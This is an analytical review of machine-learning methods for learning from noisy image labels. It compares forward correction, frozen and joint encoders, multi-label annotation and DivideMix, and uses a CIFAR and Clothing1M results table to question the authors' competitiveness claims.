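Feng and colleagues propose two ways to change the training around the loss. Both start from an encoder, the part of the network that turns a photograph into features, pretrained without labels. Both use mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs with their labels blended in the same proportion. In FEC, the encoder stays frozen and only a linear classifier learns from the noisy labels. In JEC, the encoder and classifier train together.

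Freezing the encoder prevents memorisation, because a linear classifier has far too few weights to fit 50,000 arbitrary labels. On CIFAR-10, FEC's accuracy falls only from 88.1% to 82.5% as the noise rises from 20% to 90%. But the features never improve. At 20% noise, FEC is 7.5 points behind JEC on CIFAR-10, and on Clothing1M it reaches 61.9%, below the 69.0% from plain training on the noisy labels.

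Other remedies leave the network free to learn but change its training signal. Bae and colleagues weight each photograph by the model's probability for its label divided by the probability of observing that label under the model and T, then draw training examples in proportion to the weights. At 50% noise with ten classes, a photograph has a weight of about 2 if the model gives its label a probability near 1. If that probability is 0.001, the weight is about 0.02, so the photograph is rarely drawn. Zhang and colleagues keep the forward loss and add a push toward another class when the model and T together make that class likelier than the label. The push is stronger when the difference is clearer. This adds 2.5 points to full-length forward correction on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise and 7.0 at 80%. Both methods rely on the model's early predictions, so they would reinforce its early mistakes.

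Giving each photograph several labels addresses the cause directly, since the network then has conflicting evidence about each input. Feng and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 photograph between one and ten independent noisy labels. The accuracy of forward correction rose steadily with the number of labels and approached that of an ideal selection method that knows which labels are right. Forward correction was also markedly better calibrated.

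At 50% symmetric noise, the most common label of a photograph is the true class 50% of the time with one label per photograph, 61% with three, 78% with five and 93% with ten. A memorising network would predict the most common label with or without the correction, but the correction changes its confidence. If five of ten labels say "cat" and the others name five different classes, plain training gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and forward correction gives it 0.75. For someone who only needs the class, most of the benefit would come from buying the extra labels, even without knowing T.

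### Correction against sample selection

Sample selection methods don't use T. DivideMix, the usual benchmark, trains two networks. After a short warm-up, it uses each network's losses to sort the photographs into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, on the assumption that photographs with low loss have correct labels. Each network then trains on the groups produced from the other's losses. For photographs in the high-loss group, DivideMix replaces the label with a new one based on both networks' predictions. The second network matters because a network trained on its own assessment of the labels tends to reinforce its own mistakes, and the soft targets in forward correction come from the network's own predictions in the same way.

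Feng and colleagues compare FEC and JEC with published results for DivideMix. Test accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset and noise | DivideMix | FEC | JEC | Mixup alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 96.1 | 88.1 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 94.6 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 93.2 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 76.0 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 52.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% between similar classes | 93.4 | 80.2 | 93.1 | – |
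| CIFAR-100, 20% | 77.3 | 60.5 | 73.1 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 74.6 | 58.6 | 64.9 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 60.2 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 31.5 | 44.1 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Clothing1M | 74.8 | 61.9 | 72.2 | 71.3 |

The table doesn't support their claim that their methods are "fully competitive with" sample selection. FEC beats DivideMix at 90% noise, by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.6 on CIFAR-100, and JEC comes within half a point of it in two settings. In the other five CIFAR settings, the better of the two methods trails DivideMix by 4 to 10 points, and on Clothing1M it trails by 2.5. Even this comparison favors their methods, because a user would have to know in advance which of the two to pick.

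DivideMix has the advantage of averaging two networks at test time, but this explains little of its accuracy. Li and colleagues found that one network alone still scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise and 72.8% on CIFAR-100.

It is also unclear how much the correction contributes to FEC and JEC, because the paper's table has no version of either without the forward loss. Their wins at 90% noise probably come mostly from the frozen encoder, which learned its features without labels. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, mixup alone matches JEC.

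Feng and colleagues define symmetric noise as a flip to one of the other classes. With ten classes and a 90% noise rate, this would make every label equally likely for every photograph, and no method could learn anything from the labels. The runs reached 82.5% accuracy, so they must have used the DivideMix definition, in which 19% of the labels are still right and each wrong class has 9%.

The other detail is their baseline for ordinary forward correction, which scores 79.8% on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise. The DivideMix paper reports the same score, but its best scores for forward correction are identical to those of an unrelated method in seven of eight settings. With the true matrix and a modern recipe, Zhang and colleagues got 89.1% from plain forward correction, slightly more than JEC, even though their 50% noise leaves fewer labels correct. So the table overstates how much the two remedies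 improve on forward correction.

These benchmarks also leave out the noise for which a known matrix is most useful. Li and colleagues test confusions between similar classes only up to 40%, because above 50% the labels alone are not enough to tell some classes apart. Above that level, a method that selects low-loss labels would pick the wrong ones, but forward correction with the true matrix still worked well at 60% in the 2017 experiments.
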